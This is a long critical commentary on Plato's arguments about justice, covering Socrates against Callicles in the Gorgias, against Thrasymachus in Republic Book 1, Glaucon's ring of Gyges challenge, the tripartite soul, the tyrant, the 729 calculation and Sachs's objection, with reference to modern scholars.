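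Socrates then asks how a man can avoid suffering wrong, and answers that the man must either rule the city, perhaps as a tyrant, or be a friend of whoever does (510a). Callicles is delighted with this answer. Socrates adds that a tyrant will fear anyone better than himself and despise anyone much worse, so his only real friend will be someone who shares his tastes and submits to him. A young man who wants to be safe must therefore train himself from childhood to like and dislike what his master does. He will end up as unjust as the tyrant, which Socrates considers the greatest harm.

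Callicles answers that such a man can put to death anyone who refuses to imitate the tyrant. Socrates agrees, but says that it would be a bad man killing a good one. If staying alive were the point of life, he says, people should honour ships' pilots. Yet a pilot who has brought a man, his family and his goods safely from Egypt charges two drachmas at most and behaves modestly. He does not know which passengers he has helped by saving them from drowning, since he has made none of them better (511d–512b). Socrates adds that Callicles would not let his daughter marry an engineer's son, though engineers sometimes save whole cities.

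The comparison would be fair if Callicles valued public speaking only because it saves lives, but he values it mainly because it brings power. Socrates then argues that to have great power in Athens, Callicles must actually be like the Athenian people, not just imitate them (513a–b). This may be Socrates' best argument against the real Callicles, as opposed to the lion in his speech, because an aristocrat who despises the crowd cannot rise by its votes without taking on its tastes. It is less decisive against others. Thucydides says that Pericles led the people instead of following them (2.65), and a general with a loyal army can ignore the voters' tastes.

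Callicles, who earlier scorned the majority, replies that Socrates somehow seems to be right, but that he feels as most people do and is not quite convinced (513c). Socrates attributes this to the love of the people in Callicles' soul, and says that Callicles will be persuaded if they examine the same questions often enough and better. This diagnosis may well be true, since Callicles changes his mind whenever the assembly does. But Socrates had also supplied both the questions and the answers at the most important stage of the argument, and that alone would be a reason for Callicles to withhold agreement.

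## Does Socrates refute Thrasymachus in Republic I?

Thrasymachus gives way sooner than Callicles did. Partway through the questioning he sweats and blushes, which Socrates had never seen him do, and from then on he answers only to please the company (350c–e). Many modern readers think he gave way too easily. Julia Annas called Socrates' arguments "weak and unconvincing to an amazing degree". Nawar (2018) disputes this verdict in *Thrasymachus’ Unerring Skill and the Arguments of Republic 1*, mainly by arguing that Socrates relies on claims Thrasymachus has already made, above all that a ruler in the strict sense, like any true craftsman, never makes mistakes. If that is right, the arguments could succeed against Thrasymachus and still fail against someone who never made that claim.

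### What is medicine for?

Socrates first asks whether a doctor in the strict sense makes money or treats the sick. Thrasymachus says that he treats the sick, and agrees that a ship's captain is likewise a ruler of sailors. From there Socrates argues roughly as follows (341c–342e):

1. The purpose of a craft is to benefit either the craft itself or the thing it deals with.
2. A craft has no faults, so it needs no benefit for itself.
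3. So the purpose of a craft is to benefit the thing it deals with, as medicine benefits the body.
4. A craft rules over the thing it deals with and is stronger than it.
5. Ruling a city is a craft.
6. So a ruler in the strict sense works for the benefit of his subjects, who are the weaker.

This reverses Thrasymachus' formula. Critics have often objected that Socrates infers a rule about all crafts from medicine and one or two others, when Thrasymachus could simply deny that the examples fit. The first three steps follow Nawar's reconstruction, which avoids this problem because Thrasymachus himself supplied the second premise. If no doctor makes a mistake as a doctor, medicine has no faults to correct, so any good it does must benefit something else.

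The first premise is weaker. Thrasymachus replies that shepherds fatten their sheep for the table, and Nawar points out that ancient shepherds often tended other people's flocks. The owner who eats the mutton is neither a sheep nor the craft itself, so a craft can benefit a third party. Nawar admits that Socrates never rules this out. Plato gives a clearer case in the *Sophist*, where the model craftsman is an angler, who does nothing for the fish. Socrates might say that the angler serves the people who eat the fish, but Thrasymachus could then reply that a skilled ruler serves the people who live off his subjects.

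Expert knowledge can also be used to do harm. Earlier in Book 1 (333e–334a), Socrates himself argued that the man who is best at guarding against a disease is also best at secretly causing it. He could reply that a doctor who poisons a patient is not acting as a doctor, and by Thrasymachus' strict way of speaking he would be right. But a tyrant who knows what makes a city flourish also knows how to keep it weak, and he can do so whether or not we call him a ruler.

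Socrates' conclusion is more plausible as an account of the purpose of ruling. Lane (2023), in *Plato and the Idea of Political Office*, argues that Plato took the purpose of political office to be the good of the ruled, and that Athenian institutions had the same purpose. In the fourth century every Athenian official had to pass an audit at the end of his term, in which he accounted for the public money he had spent and answered any complaints from citizens. Penalties for abuse of power ranged from fines to death. So the Athenians judged their officials by a standard that Thrasymachus' ruler in the strict sense would fail. But the audits also give Thrasymachus some support, since the city would hardly have needed them if it had trusted its officials to serve it.

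### The craft of earning wages

Socrates answers the point about shepherds by accusing Thrasymachus of dropping his strict way of speaking. Thrasymachus described the true doctor, he says, but his shepherd thinks like a dinner guest or a dealer (345c–d). Tanaka (2011) explains the case for Thrasymachus. A shepherd's work belongs to a series of purposes, since he may tend the sheep to earn wages from his master, and earn wages to support himself. This seems a natural description of why people work. Socrates tries to show that the wages nevertheless do not come from shepherding (345e–347d):

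1. Each craft provides a benefit of its own, as medicine provides health and navigation provides safety at sea.
2. Doctors, captains and builders all earn wages, so wages are not the special benefit of medicine, navigation or building.
3. So wages come from a further craft, wage-earning, which these people practise alongside their own.
4. So a craftsman gets no benefit from his own craft unless he receives wages as well.
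5. Ruling is a craft, so ruling does not benefit the ruler, and that is why rulers demand wages.

Socrates supports the first premise with the example of a captain whose health improves because sailing agrees with him. Nobody would conclude that navigation is a kind of medicine (346b). In the same way, a doctor's fee does not make medicine a kind of money-making.

Several critics object that wage-earning benefits the person who practises it, so Socrates has invented an exception to his own rule. Nawar replies that the rule still holds for other crafts. He adds that the odd new craft is Thrasymachus' problem, because Thrasymachus insisted that a craft is responsible only for its own proper work. Both replies seem fair, but Thrasymachus can still easily escape the argument. He can agree that a tyrant practises two crafts, ruling and enriching himself, just as a doctor practises medicine and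 wage-earning, since this leaves the tyrant as rich as before.

Socrates' claim that rulers want wages because ruling does them no good is also doubtful. When he asks whether true rulers rule willingly, Thrasymachus says he knows they do (345e). Socrates answers that people accept office for money, for honour, or to escape a penalty, and that for the best people the penalty is being governed by someone worse. In a city of good men, he says, people would compete to avoid office as they now compete to get it (347d). He thereby concedes that most people now want to rule, and a man who enjoys giving orders may benefit from ruling even without wages.

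Lane draws attention to the conditions that Socrates later imposes on the rulers of the ideal city. They receive only enough to live on, and the law forbids them to own land or houses or to handle gold and silver, because with such property they would become "despots and enemies" of the other citizens (417a–b). These rulers are the wisest and most virtuous people in the city. If skill in ruling were enough to make people work for their subjects, these rulers would not need such laws.

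### What does a skilled person aim at?

The craft arguments are more interesting as arguments about practical reason, or reasoning about what to do. Thrasymachus assumes that an intelligent person pursues his own advantage, so anyone who works for someone else's must be simple-minded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Socrates and Thrasymachus are really disputing this assumption when they argue about doctors and shepherds.

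Socrates has a good point here. A doctor who prescribes a useless drug because it earns him more may be reasoning well as a businessman, but he is reasoning badly as a doctor. We can judge this without knowing what he earned, because the test is whether the patient recovers. So at least one kind of intelligent activity succeeds by doing good to someone else, and nobody thinks a doctor is a simpleton for being good at it.

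But a doctor can't learn from medicine how much of his life to give to it. If a patient knocks at midnight, the doctor has to weigh the patient's health against his own sleep, his fee and his family. Thrasymachus can say that an intelligent man decides by asking what is best for himself. Socrates would not object, since he wants to show that the just man lives better. So he needs an account of what is good for a person, which the example of the doctor cannot provide.

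### Tuning a lyre

Socrates next attacks Thrasymachus' claim that injustice is good judgment and justice only simplicity (349a–350c). The argument turns on the verb *pleonektein*, "to have more" or "to outdo", which is related to *pleonexia*. Baima, in *Socrates, Thrasymachus, and Competition among the Unjust*, sets out the steps, which come to this:

1. A just man wants to outdo unjust men but not other just men, whereas an unjust man wants to outdo everyone.
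2. An expert wants to outdo non-experts but not other experts, whereas an ignorant man wants to outdo everyone.
3. Experts are wise and good at what they do, and ignorant people are neither.
4. People have the qualities of those they resemble.
5. So the just man is wise and good, and the unjust man is ignorant and bad.

Socrates illustrates the second premise with a musician tuning a lyre. Suppose one string vibrates 200 times a second and the player wants another to sound an octave higher. It must vibrate 400 times a second. A second expert will also aim at 400, because a string at 420 would be out of tune, so neither expert tries to go beyond the other. Both do better than a beginner who stops at 420.

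In the lyre example, to "outdo" someone means to go past the correct pitch or to get closer to it than he does. But when Socrates says that the unjust man wants to outdo everyone, he means that the man wants a larger share than anyone else. If two brothers inherit a farm and one takes three quarters of it, he gets what he was aiming at, unlike the beginner, who missed the right pitch by mistake. Thrasymachus agreed that the unjust man outdoes others in the sense of taking more from them, so Socrates cannot use the lyre to show that the unjust man is ignorant unless he first shows that there is a correct share, as there is a correct pitch.

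Baima tries to answer two other objections, both from Rachel Barney. The first is that craftsmen do compete with one another, as Hesiod said when he praised their rivalry, and the second is that beginners usually try to copy experts, not to beat them. Baima replies that Socrates means only ignorant people who claim knowledge they lack. Some sincerely believe that they know better than everyone else, and others, like Thrasymachus, mainly want to win the argument. This makes the second premise more believable, but only for people who claim special knowledge, and a man who robs his neighbours need not claim any.

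Nawar defends the premise that experts do not try to outdo one another by appealing to Thrasymachus's own claim that a true craftsman never makes a mistake. If that is so, no true doctor can improve on another's treatment, and a doctor who knew this would not try. Thrasymachus therefore cannot consistently object that experts compete. Someone who thinks that even good doctors make mistakes can still say that they often try to do better than one another, and that medicine improves as a result.

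The fourth premise is the least believable. A loyal pirate takes no more than his share from his shipmates, but as much as he can from merchants. He outdoes only people unlike himself, as Socrates says experts and just men do, yet it would be strange to conclude that he is wise and good.

The lyre example works better against Thrasymachus' assumption that goods are zero-sum, so that one person gains only what another loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the goods of the crafts are not zero-sum. A doctor who cures one patient does not make another ill, and one musician can play in tune without preventing another from doing so. That refutes the assumption as a claim about all goods. But two doctors in the same town may still compete for the same fees, and fees are the sort of good Thrasymachus cares about. He could answer that a life goes well through wealth and power,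 and Socrates has not yet shown that health or music is better to live for.

### Thieves who share fairly

After he blushes, Thrasymachus says he will nod along, as people do when old women tell stories (350e). His agreement counts for little from then on, so the remaining premises have to be believable without it.

Socrates now asks whether injustice makes people strong, and he begins with conquest. He describes a city that unjustly enslaves other cities, and Thrasymachus says that the best city, being the most completely unjust, will do this most of all (351b). Socrates then asks whether a city, an army or a band of robbers could achieve an unjust aim if its members wronged one another. Thrasymachus agrees that it could not, since they would hate and fight each other. Nawar gives a simplified version of the argument:

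1. If the parts of something wrong one another, it is at odds with itself and cannot act successfully.
2. Something is unjust if and only if its parts wrong one another.
3. So whatever is unjust cannot act successfully.

The first premise is plausible, although fear can sometimes hold a gang together as well as fairness can. The second premise is false of gangs. Suppose four robbers take 400 drachmas from a traveller, keep 100 each and stay friends. No robber has wronged another, but the gang is still unjust because it robbed the traveller. The robbers' fairness to one another also helps them rob other travellers.

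Socrates says that people who carry out unjust plans together must have some justice in them, which keeps them from wronging one another while they wrong their victims, and that they are only half corrupt (352c). This is a difficulty for Thrasymachus' ideal of complete injustice, since even a tyrant needs guards and officials who can rely on him. But Thrasymachus could adjust the ideal and say that a clever man deals fairly with the accomplices he needs and takes what he can from everyone else.

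The argument therefore gives the Athenians no reason to spare the Melians. The Athenians who besieged them kept their agreements with one another well enough to stay for the winter and win. Socrates explains why such an army succeeds, and an Athenian general could use his explanation to conquer more islands.

To protect outsiders, Socrates would have to add a further argument, such as that Athens and Melos belong to a larger community whose members all do better if they treat each other fairly. The Melians had made a similar appeal, which did not move the envoys. Socrates does add that the gods are just, so that an unjust man is their enemy (352a–b). Thrasymachus lets this pass with a sneer, and the envoys at Melos believed that gods rule wherever they can.

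A third possibility is that wronging outsiders damages the wrongdoer himself. Socrates prepares for this by saying that injustice sets a single person at odds with himself, as it does a gang, so that he cannot act (351e–352a). But Book 1 does not explain what the parts of a soul are or how one could wrong another. *Appreciating Republic 1* cites the philosopher Raphael Demos, who found Plato's idea of justice odd because it concerns how a person stands towards himself, whereas justice ordinarily concerns how he treats others. A person may be at peace with himself while wronging others, as when an embezzler calmly follows one plan for twenty years, and an honest man may struggle with himself before he returns a lost purse.

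### The work of the soul

Socrates' last argument starts from tools and parts of the body (352d–354a). He says that the function of a thing is the work that it alone can do, or that it does better than anything else. A man can cut a vine with a carving knife, but a pruning knife does it best, so cutting vines is the function of a pruning knife. Whatever has a function also has a virtue, the quality that enables it to do its work well. He then applies this to the soul:

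1. The function of the soul is to manage, rule, deliberate and live.
2. A soul does these things well only if it has its proper virtue.
3. Justice is the virtue of the soul.
4. So a just man lives well and an unjust man lives badly.
5. Whoever lives well is happy.
6. So the just man is happy and the unjust man is wretched.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates' function argument is a close ancestor of one in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, and it keeps the Homeric idea that virtue is whatever makes a man good at his role. Thrasymachus admires effective rulers, so he can hardly object to that idea. But he has good reason to reject the third premise, that justice is the virtue of the soul. Socrates says they have already agreed on it, but that agreement came from the argument about the lyre, so the doubts about that argument apply here too.

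Even if some virtue does make a soul deliberate well, Thrasymachus could say that this virtue is cunning. A sharp pruning knife cuts a neighbour's vines as well as its owner's, and a soul that deliberates well might plan a theft as well as it plans a harvest. Socrates would have to show that theft itself makes the soul do its work badly. The fifth premise is also open to the objection that arose in the *Gorgias*, since "living well" can mean living rightly or prospering.

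Nawar suggests that the idea of function also helps Socrates answer Thrasymachus's comparison of rulers to shepherds. A good shepherd makes his sheep healthy, and healthy sheep are useful to people, so both sides gain. This is a fair reply to the claim that one side must always lose, at least when the sheep are kept for wool, but it is weaker when they are raised for meat. It also assumes that sheep exist partly for the benefit of people, and a tyrant who thought the same of his subjects could use the argument to defend himself.

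### The greedy guest

Thrasymachus tells Socrates to take this conclusion as his treat for the festival of the Thracian goddess Bendis. Socrates answers that he has not dined well, and that it is his own fault (354a–c). He compares himself to a greedy guest who grabs at each dish as it goes by before he has properly enjoyed the last. He set out to discover what justice is, but before finding an answer he turned to whether it is wisdom or ignorance, and then to whether it pays. As a result, he says, he knows nothing, because he can hardly know whether justice is a virtue or makes a person happy when he does not know what it is.

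Socrates ends Book 1 by saying that he cannot know whether justice is a virtue until he knows what it is. As a general rule this is too strict, since people knew that hemlock was poisonous long before anyone could say what was in it. But they could recognize the plant, whereas in Book 1 the word "justice" applies to something different from one argument to the next. In the lyre argument, the just man is someone who does not try to outdo other just men. Among the thieves, justice is fair dealing within a group, in a single person it is inner agreement, and in the last argument it is whatever makes a soul work well. Socrates needs to show that these go together before he can use a proof about one of them to draw conclusions about the others.

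A more careful defender of Thrasymachus could also drop the claim that true rulers never make mistakes and keep only the charge that governments make laws for their own benefit. Nawar's defence of the arguments about medicine and the lyre depends on the claim about true rulers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, Socrates nowhere refutes the charge against existing cities. It adds that Plato's own political views seem to support the charge. But the charge does not show that injustice makes the rulers happy. Socrates is not satisfied with his treatment of that question, and neither are Plato's brothers Glaucon and Adeimantus, who make him begin again at the start of Book 2.

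## Would injustice pay if it could never be punished?

At the start of Book 2 of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon says that Thrasymachus gave up too soon, like a snake that Socrates had charmed. Glaucon therefore restates the case for injustice as strongly as he can. He says he does not believe it, but he has never heard anyone refute it to his satisfaction.

Glaucon begins by sorting good things into three kinds (*Republic* 357b–d). We want joy and harmless pleasures only for their own sake. We want understanding, sight and health both for their own sake and for their results. Exercise, medical treatment and earning money are a nuisance, and we put up with them only for what they bring. Socrates says justice belongs with health and sight. Glaucon replies that most people class it with medical treatment, as something they would gladly avoid if they could have the benefits without it.

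He therefore asks Socrates to ignore wages and reputation and explain what justice and injustice do to the soul of the person who has them. This means Socrates cannot answer that the just man gets good harvests, as Hesiod did, or reply to Antiphon that secret crimes usually come to light.

Glaucon wants Socrates to praise justice for itself and also to show that it benefits the just person, which modern readers often find confusing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic*, Socrates can do both if happiness consists in living justly rather than resulting from it.

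### A compact among people who fear each other

Glaucon first reports what people say about the origin of justice (358e–359b). They say that by nature it is good to do wrong and bad to suffer it, but that the harm of suffering wrong is greater than the benefit of doing it. Once people have done wrong and suffered it, those who cannot do the one and escape the other agree neither to do wrong nor to suffer it. They call whatever the agreement commands lawful and just. On this account, justice is a compromise between the best condition, which is doing wrong with impunity, and the worst, which is suffering wrong with no means of revenge.

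Suppose a theft brings the thief 5 and costs the victim 8. A man who robs once and is robbed once loses 3, so he has reason to agree to a compact under which nobody steals. Penner, in *Platonic Justice and What We Mean by 'Justice'*, describes happiness in Glaucon's theory as a zero-sum game. But in such a game the theft would cost the victim only 5, so the man would break even and gain nothing from the compact. Glaucon's theory works better if wrongdoing costs victims more than it brings wrongdoers.

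A man who can rob others without being robbed himself would lose by joining a compact against injustice. Glaucon says that anyone who was able to do wrong and was really "a man" would be mad to sign it (359b). Callicles also thought that the weak made the rules, but he had to suppose that they indoctrinate the strong. In Glaucon's story, the weak make a sensible bargain and need not deceive anybody.

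### The ring

Glaucon tells a story about an ancestor of Gyges, a king of Lydia in western Asia Minor, to show that people keep the compact unwillingly. The man was a shepherd who served the king of the time. After a storm and an earthquake he climbed into a chasm, found a corpse larger than human size inside a hollow bronze horse, and took the gold ring from its hand. At the shepherds' monthly meeting he happened to turn the ring's setting towards his palm, and the others began to talk as if he had left. He tested the ring until he was sure it made him invisible. Then he got himself sent to the palace as a messenger, seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the throne (359d–360b).

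Glaucon imagines giving a ring of invisibility to a just man and another to an unjust man. He argues that both would take what they liked from the market, enter any house, sleep with anyone they pleased, and kill people or free them from prison. If a man with a ring refused to do any wrong, everyone who knew would think him a fool, but they would praise him in front of one another for fear of being wronged themselves.

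Glaucon's challenge is stronger than Thrasymachus' because it does not divide people into strong and weak. Thrasymachus' argument depended on rulers who exploit their subjects and never make mistakes, so a reader who will never rule could ignore much of it. Glaucon's shepherd has no special gifts and becomes powerful by luck. The "real man" who would refuse the compact could therefore be anybody who can do wrong safely, such as a clerk who notices that nobody checks the accounts. Glaucon can also explain why most people are usually honest, since they rarely get such a chance.

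The story of the ring is not evidence that everyone would behave like the shepherd. Some people return a lost purse when nobody is watching, though Glaucon could say they formed the habit while others were watching. More importantly, his speech confuses what people would do with what is good for them. He says that every man believes injustice benefits him more than justice, and that on this theory every man is right (360d). The story supports at most the claim about belief. If a host offered unlimited free wine, most guests might drink too much, and it would still be bad for them.

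### A just man on the rack

In his third step, Glaucon compares two lives (360e–362c). The unjust man works like a first-rate pilot or doctor, who knows what he can and cannot do and corrects his own slips. He is persuasive and brave, with friends, money and a perfect reputation for justice. The just man has nothing except his justice. Everyone thinks he is wicked until he dies, and he is whipped, racked, chained, blinded with a burning iron and finally crucified. The unjust man holds office, marries into any family he likes, wins his lawsuits, and sacrifices so generously that he can expect the gods to favour him as well.

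Glaucon makes the comparison extreme because an honest man usually also has a good name, which makes it hard to tell which of the two benefits him. By giving the good name to the cheat, Glaucon leaves justice as the only thing that could make the honest man's life better. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Socrates does not have to prove that the man on the rack is happy, only that he is closer to happiness than the cheat. In Book 1 Socrates had made the stronger claim that justice is enough to make a person happy.

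Plato's other brother, Adeimantus, argues that fear of the gods need not deter the unjust. Fathers tell their sons to be just, he says, but praise only the reputation that justice brings, and begging priests offer rich men rites that they say cancel their crimes. A clever young man will reason that if the gods do not exist or do not care, he need not hide from them. If they do care, he knows about them only from the poets, who also say that gifts and prayers win them over. He will conclude that he should do wrong and pay for the sacrifices out of the profits (365d–366a).

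### A soul in three parts

Socrates answers that he must first find out what justice is, and he looks for it in an imaginary city. Its rulers know what is good for the whole city, its soldiers defend it, and its farmers and craftsmen supply it. The city is just when each class does its own work and does not meddle in the others' work. He then asks whether the soul has three matching parts.

His argument starts from the principle (436b) that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same object. Yet a thirsty man sometimes refuses to drink, perhaps because he is about to have surgery. Something in him pulls him towards the water and something else holds him back, so Socrates concludes that the soul has at least two parts. **Appetite** hungers, thirsts, lusts, and wants the money to satisfy these desires, while **reason** works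 out what is better.

Socrates argues for a third part of the soul with a story about Leontius, who was walking up to Athens from its harbour when he saw corpses lying near the executioner. He wanted to look but was disgusted with himself, and for a while he covered his face. Then he ran up to the bodies and told his eyes to take their fill of the fine sight (439e–440a). Because Leontius was angry with his own desire, Socrates thinks anger cannot belong to appetite. He thinks it cannot belong to reason either, since small children are full of anger long before they can reason. He calls this third part **spirit** and says it sides with reason unless a bad upbringing has spoiled it.

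The argument does not prove that there are exactly three parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that some scholars doubt whether Leontius' disgust requires a part of its own, and that others think the many desires within appetite would conflict and so require further divisions. Plato's answer to Glaucon could still hold if the number were different, because it needs only a part that can judge what is good for the whole person and other parts that can overpower it.

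Socrates says that a person is just when each part of the soul does its own work: reason rules on behalf of the whole, spirit supports it, and appetite accepts its rule. To check this definition against ordinary ideas of justice, he asks whether such a man would embezzle a deposit of gold, rob a temple, betray his friends, break an oath, commit adultery or neglect his parents. Glaucon agrees that he is the last person who would (442e–443a). Socrates adds that justice is really about a man's inner affairs, and that a just act is one that preserves or helps to produce this inner order (443c–e).

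Socrates then compares justice to health. In a healthy body the elements rule and obey one another according to nature, and in a just soul the parts do the same. Glaucon now finds his own question absurd. Nobody thinks life is worth living with a ruined body, even with every kind of food, drink and power, so it can hardly be worth living with a ruined soul (445a–b).

This supplies the account missing from Book 1 of the parts of the soul and how they can conflict. It also explains how justice could be good both in itself and for its results, since Glaucon had listed health among goods of that kind. But the comparison with health works only if unjust people's souls are disordered, and Glaucon described his successful criminal without any sign of disorder.

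### The man with a master passion

In Books 8 and 9, Socrates tries to describe the symptoms of injustice. He lists five kinds of people, each resembling a kind of city. Reason rules the best man, whom he calls kingly. Spirit rules the timocratic man, who lives for honour, and the love of money rules the oligarchic man. The democratic man gives every desire its turn. In the tyrannical man one overgrown passion, which Plato compares to a great winged drone, takes over the soul and kills off any sense of shame.

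This man spends his income on feasts and lovers, then borrows. When nobody will lend to him, he steals from his parents, and if they resist he beats them. Next he breaks into houses, pulls cloaks off people at night and robs temples. He flatters anyone he needs something from and drops them once he has it, so he is always somebody's master or slave and never a friend (573d–576a).

Socrates thinks such a man is even worse off if he becomes a real tyrant, and explains why with a thought experiment (578d–579c). A rich man with fifty slaves sleeps soundly because the whole city would come to his aid. Suppose a god carried him off to a desert with his family and all his slaves. He would be terrified and would have to flatter the slaves and promise them freedom. Suppose the god then surrounded him with neighbours who punished anyone claiming to own another person. A tyrant lives like this, Socrates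 says, too frightened to travel or go to a festival and envious of any citizen who can. He adds that the right judge of a tyrant's happiness is someone who has lived in the same house as one. Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue, suspects that Plato was thinking of himself and Dionysius I, the tyrant of Syracuse.

Plato's account of the tyrant is a convincing picture of addiction and despotism. It is a good answer to Polus and Thrasymachus, who called successful tyrants happy, but a weaker one to Glaucon. The tyrant is afraid because people know he is unjust, whereas everybody trusts Glaucon's unjust man. If his neighbours are honest, he can safely trust them too. His friends love him for qualities he only pretends to have, which is a real loss, but Glaucon's just man has no friends at all because everyone thinks he is unjust.

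Plato's oligarchic man is closer than the tyrant to the person Glaucon described. He is thrifty and respectable, and he cheats only when it is safe, for instance as the guardian of an orphan (554c). Socrates says this man is divided against himself, because he restrains his worse desires for fear of losing his property, not because reason has tamed them. But Socrates ranks him third of the five in happiness, well above the tyrant. Proving that the tyrant is wretched therefore does not settle whether careful dishonesty makes a person better off.

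Two further arguments, both about pleasure, apply to every kind of unjust person. In the first (580d–583a), the pleasure of learning belongs to the reasoning part of the soul, that of honour to spirit and that of gain to appetite. Lovers of wisdom, honour and money each say that their own life is the most pleasant, so Socrates asks who is best qualified to judge. He chooses the lover of wisdom, who reasons best and has known the pleasures of gain and honour since childhood, while the money-lover has never tasted those of learning. However, the lover of wisdom has tasted gain only in ordinary amounts, and someone who judges arguments well may enjoy different things from a merchant.

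In the other argument, Socrates claims that most bodily pleasures are only relief from pain (583b–587a). Someone who rises from the bottom to the middle, and has never seen the top, will think that he is at the top. In the same way, a man who stops being hungry mistakes relief for true pleasure. Socrates admits exceptions, such as a pleasant smell that follows no pain. He claims that learning gives a truer pleasure because it fills the soul with things that are more real and do not change. This improves on the leaking jars of the *Gorgias*, because it explains why a man like Callicles might be wrong about his own enjoyment. But the fact that a truth never changes does not make learning it more pleasant, and the merchant may say that a good dinner is more than the end of hunger.

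### The number 729

Socrates then calculates how much more pleasantly the king lives than the tyrant (587b–588a). The steps are these:

1. In order of happiness, the five men are the king, the timocrat, the oligarch, the democrat and the tyrant.
2. Greeks counted both ends of a series, so the oligarch is third from the king, and the tyrant is third from the oligarch.
3. Three times three is nine, which measures the tyrant's distance from true pleasure.
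4. Cubing this number gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729.
5. So the king lives 729 times more pleasantly than the tyrant, and the tyrant more painfully by the same amount.

Socrates adds that the number 729 suits human lives, if days, nights, months and years belong to them. According to the Roman writer Censorinus, the Pythagorean philosopher Philolaus counted 364½ days in a year, which makes 729 when days and nights are counted separately. Plato may mean that the king is better off at every hour of the year.

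Socrates' arithmetic is correct, but there is no good reason for two of the steps. Counting straight down the list puts the tyrant fifth from the king, not ninth. Socrates gets nine because he counts the oligarch twice and then multiplies. Multiplying would make sense if moving two places down the list always cut a man's pleasure to a third, but nothing in the earlier arguments shows this. Nor does Socrates explain why he cubes the result. Without the cube the answer would be 9, and cubing the tyrant's place on the list would give 125.

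The ratio also makes sense only if the tyrant's life contains more pleasure than pain, and Socrates has just described that life as full of terror and pain. If the tyrant's life is worth minus 1, multiplying by 729 gives the king's life a value of minus 729, which would make it worse than the tyrant's.

Glaucon calls the calculation overwhelming and baffling, and Shorey advises in a note against taking it too seriously. He thinks Plato enjoyed playing with mathematical symbols, and he quotes William Temple, who read the passage as a satire on mystical numbers. Shorey's advice seems right, because the calculation assumes the ranking of the five lives and so cannot support it.

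Socrates is more persuasive when he compares the soul to a many-headed beast, a lion and a man joined together inside a human skin (588b–589b). Whoever says that injustice pays is saying that it pays to feed the beast and starve the man. Nobody would think it profitable to take gold if it meant selling his son or daughter to cruel masters, so nobody should take gold that enslaves the best part of himself. The argument is powerful if unjust gains always enslave the best part of the person who takes them.

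### Did Plato change the subject?

In 1963 the philosopher David Sachs argued that Plato had not shown that people are better off being just even when they could be unjust without punishment. According to Sachs, Thrasymachus and Glaucon were talking about ordinary or "vulgar" justice, which means not doing things such as stealing, killing and committing adultery. Socrates proves, at best, that people with well-ordered souls are happier. To connect the two, *Minding the Gap* (2005) argues, Plato must show both that anyone with a well-ordered soul is just in the ordinary sense and that anyone who is just in the ordinary sense has a well-ordered soul.

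Socrates' proof does not show that stealing is bad for anyone if people with well-ordered souls might still steal. It also gives honest people no assurance that honesty will benefit them if their souls might be disordered.

Sachs thought that wisdom, courage and self-control, as Plato describes them, are compatible with many ordinary crimes. *a community of parts* (2023) quotes him as saying it is tempting to conclude only that Plato's just man could not commit crimes in a foolish, cowardly or uncontrolled way. Socrates asks whether his just man would embezzle a deposit, and Glaucon agrees that he would not, but neither gives an argument.

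Penner replies that Sachs confuses what people think justice is with what it really is. Early Greeks called epilepsy the Sacred Disease because they thought a god or spirit caused it. But parents who sent for help wanted help with whatever their child really had, so a doctor who treated a brain disorder was giving them the help they asked for. Likewise, Penner argues, Thrasymachus meant to talk about the real nature of justice, even if he was wrong about it. So if justice is order in the soul, he was talking about order in the soul.

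This reply depends on Plato being right about what justice is, and Penner accepts that readers need at least some initial reason to think he is. The epilepsy example shows what kind of reason they need. The doctor and the parents are talking about the same disease because the doctor's theory explains the same seizures. For justice, the equivalent of the seizures is conduct such as returning deposits and keeping oaths. If well-ordered people were as likely as anyone else to embezzle, order in the soul would be a poor theory of justice. So Penner still needs to link a well-ordered soul to ordinary honesty.

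Another reply is that Plato was perhaps defending good character as a whole. The modern guide *Plato's Republic* points out that *dikaiosyne*, the Greek word translated as "justice", can be broader than the English word, and Aristotle distinguished a general sense from a specific one. But Glaucon's examples are theft, adultery and murder, so a defence of good character answers him only if good character rules out these acts.

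Plato's account of upbringing links a well-ordered soul to honest conduct more directly. The man Socrates imagines guarding the deposit was born and raised in the just city, and Socrates says that just acts produce justice in the soul as healthy habits produce health (444c–d). If nobody acquires a well-ordered soul without years of practice in honest dealing, well-ordered people will have honest habits. This assumes that no other training would work. But a strict military academy might produce disciplined officers who never cheat one another yet plunder foreigners without hesitation.

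Plato has a harder time showing that every honest person has a well-ordered soul. Glaucon makes this a little easier, because his just man stays just through disgrace and torture and so must have a settled character. Someone who is honest only out of fear would fail this test, and Plato can say that he was never really just. But a kind and truthful shoemaker might pass it while still struggling with his temper and appetite. For people whose own reason is too weak to govern them, Socrates recommends the rule of someone wiser (590c–d), and he insists that this rule, unlike the kind Thrasymachus described, is for their benefit. They may well gain from it, but then an ordinary honest person depends on good rulers for some of the benefit that Glaucon wanted justice to bring by itself.

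### The disciplined exploiter

Suppose a banker steals from his clients for thirty years. He eats plainly, never loses his temper, is loyal to his wife and takes only what nobody will miss. His soul looks orderly and seems to be ruled by reason.

Plato would deny that reason rules the banker's soul. He remarks that people who are bad but clever have keen sight, and that their sharpness serves evil (519a). *A community of parts* suggests this passage as an answer to Sachs. In Book 8, the oligarchic man allows his reason to think only about how to turn a little money into more (553d), so his reason does the calculating but does not choose the goal. The banker's soul is quiet because appetite rules it, or spirit if he steals to become a great man in the city.

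This answer depends on Plato's view that reason has its own desire, for learning and truth, and that of the three parts it cares least about money and reputation (581b). In Book 6 Socrates adds that when a man's desires flow strongly towards one thing, they weaken in other directions, like a diverted stream (485d). A man whose reason truly rules will therefore have little interest in what thieves usually want. The argument is reasonable and covers most real exploiters, who want wealth or power.

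This argument shows only that the lover of truth lacks the usual motives for injustice. Suppose an astronomer embezzles an orphan's inheritance to build an observatory. He is not seeking bodily pleasure or reputation, and he uses the money to pursue truth, which Plato says reason loves. To show that a lover of truth would not do this, Plato has to say that reason also cares about what is good for other people. He could argue that anyone who understands goodness will want to see it everywhere, in the orphan's life as well as in their own. But he does not establish this in Book 4, where he says only that a wise man's reason knows what benefits each part of his soul and the soul as a whole (442c).

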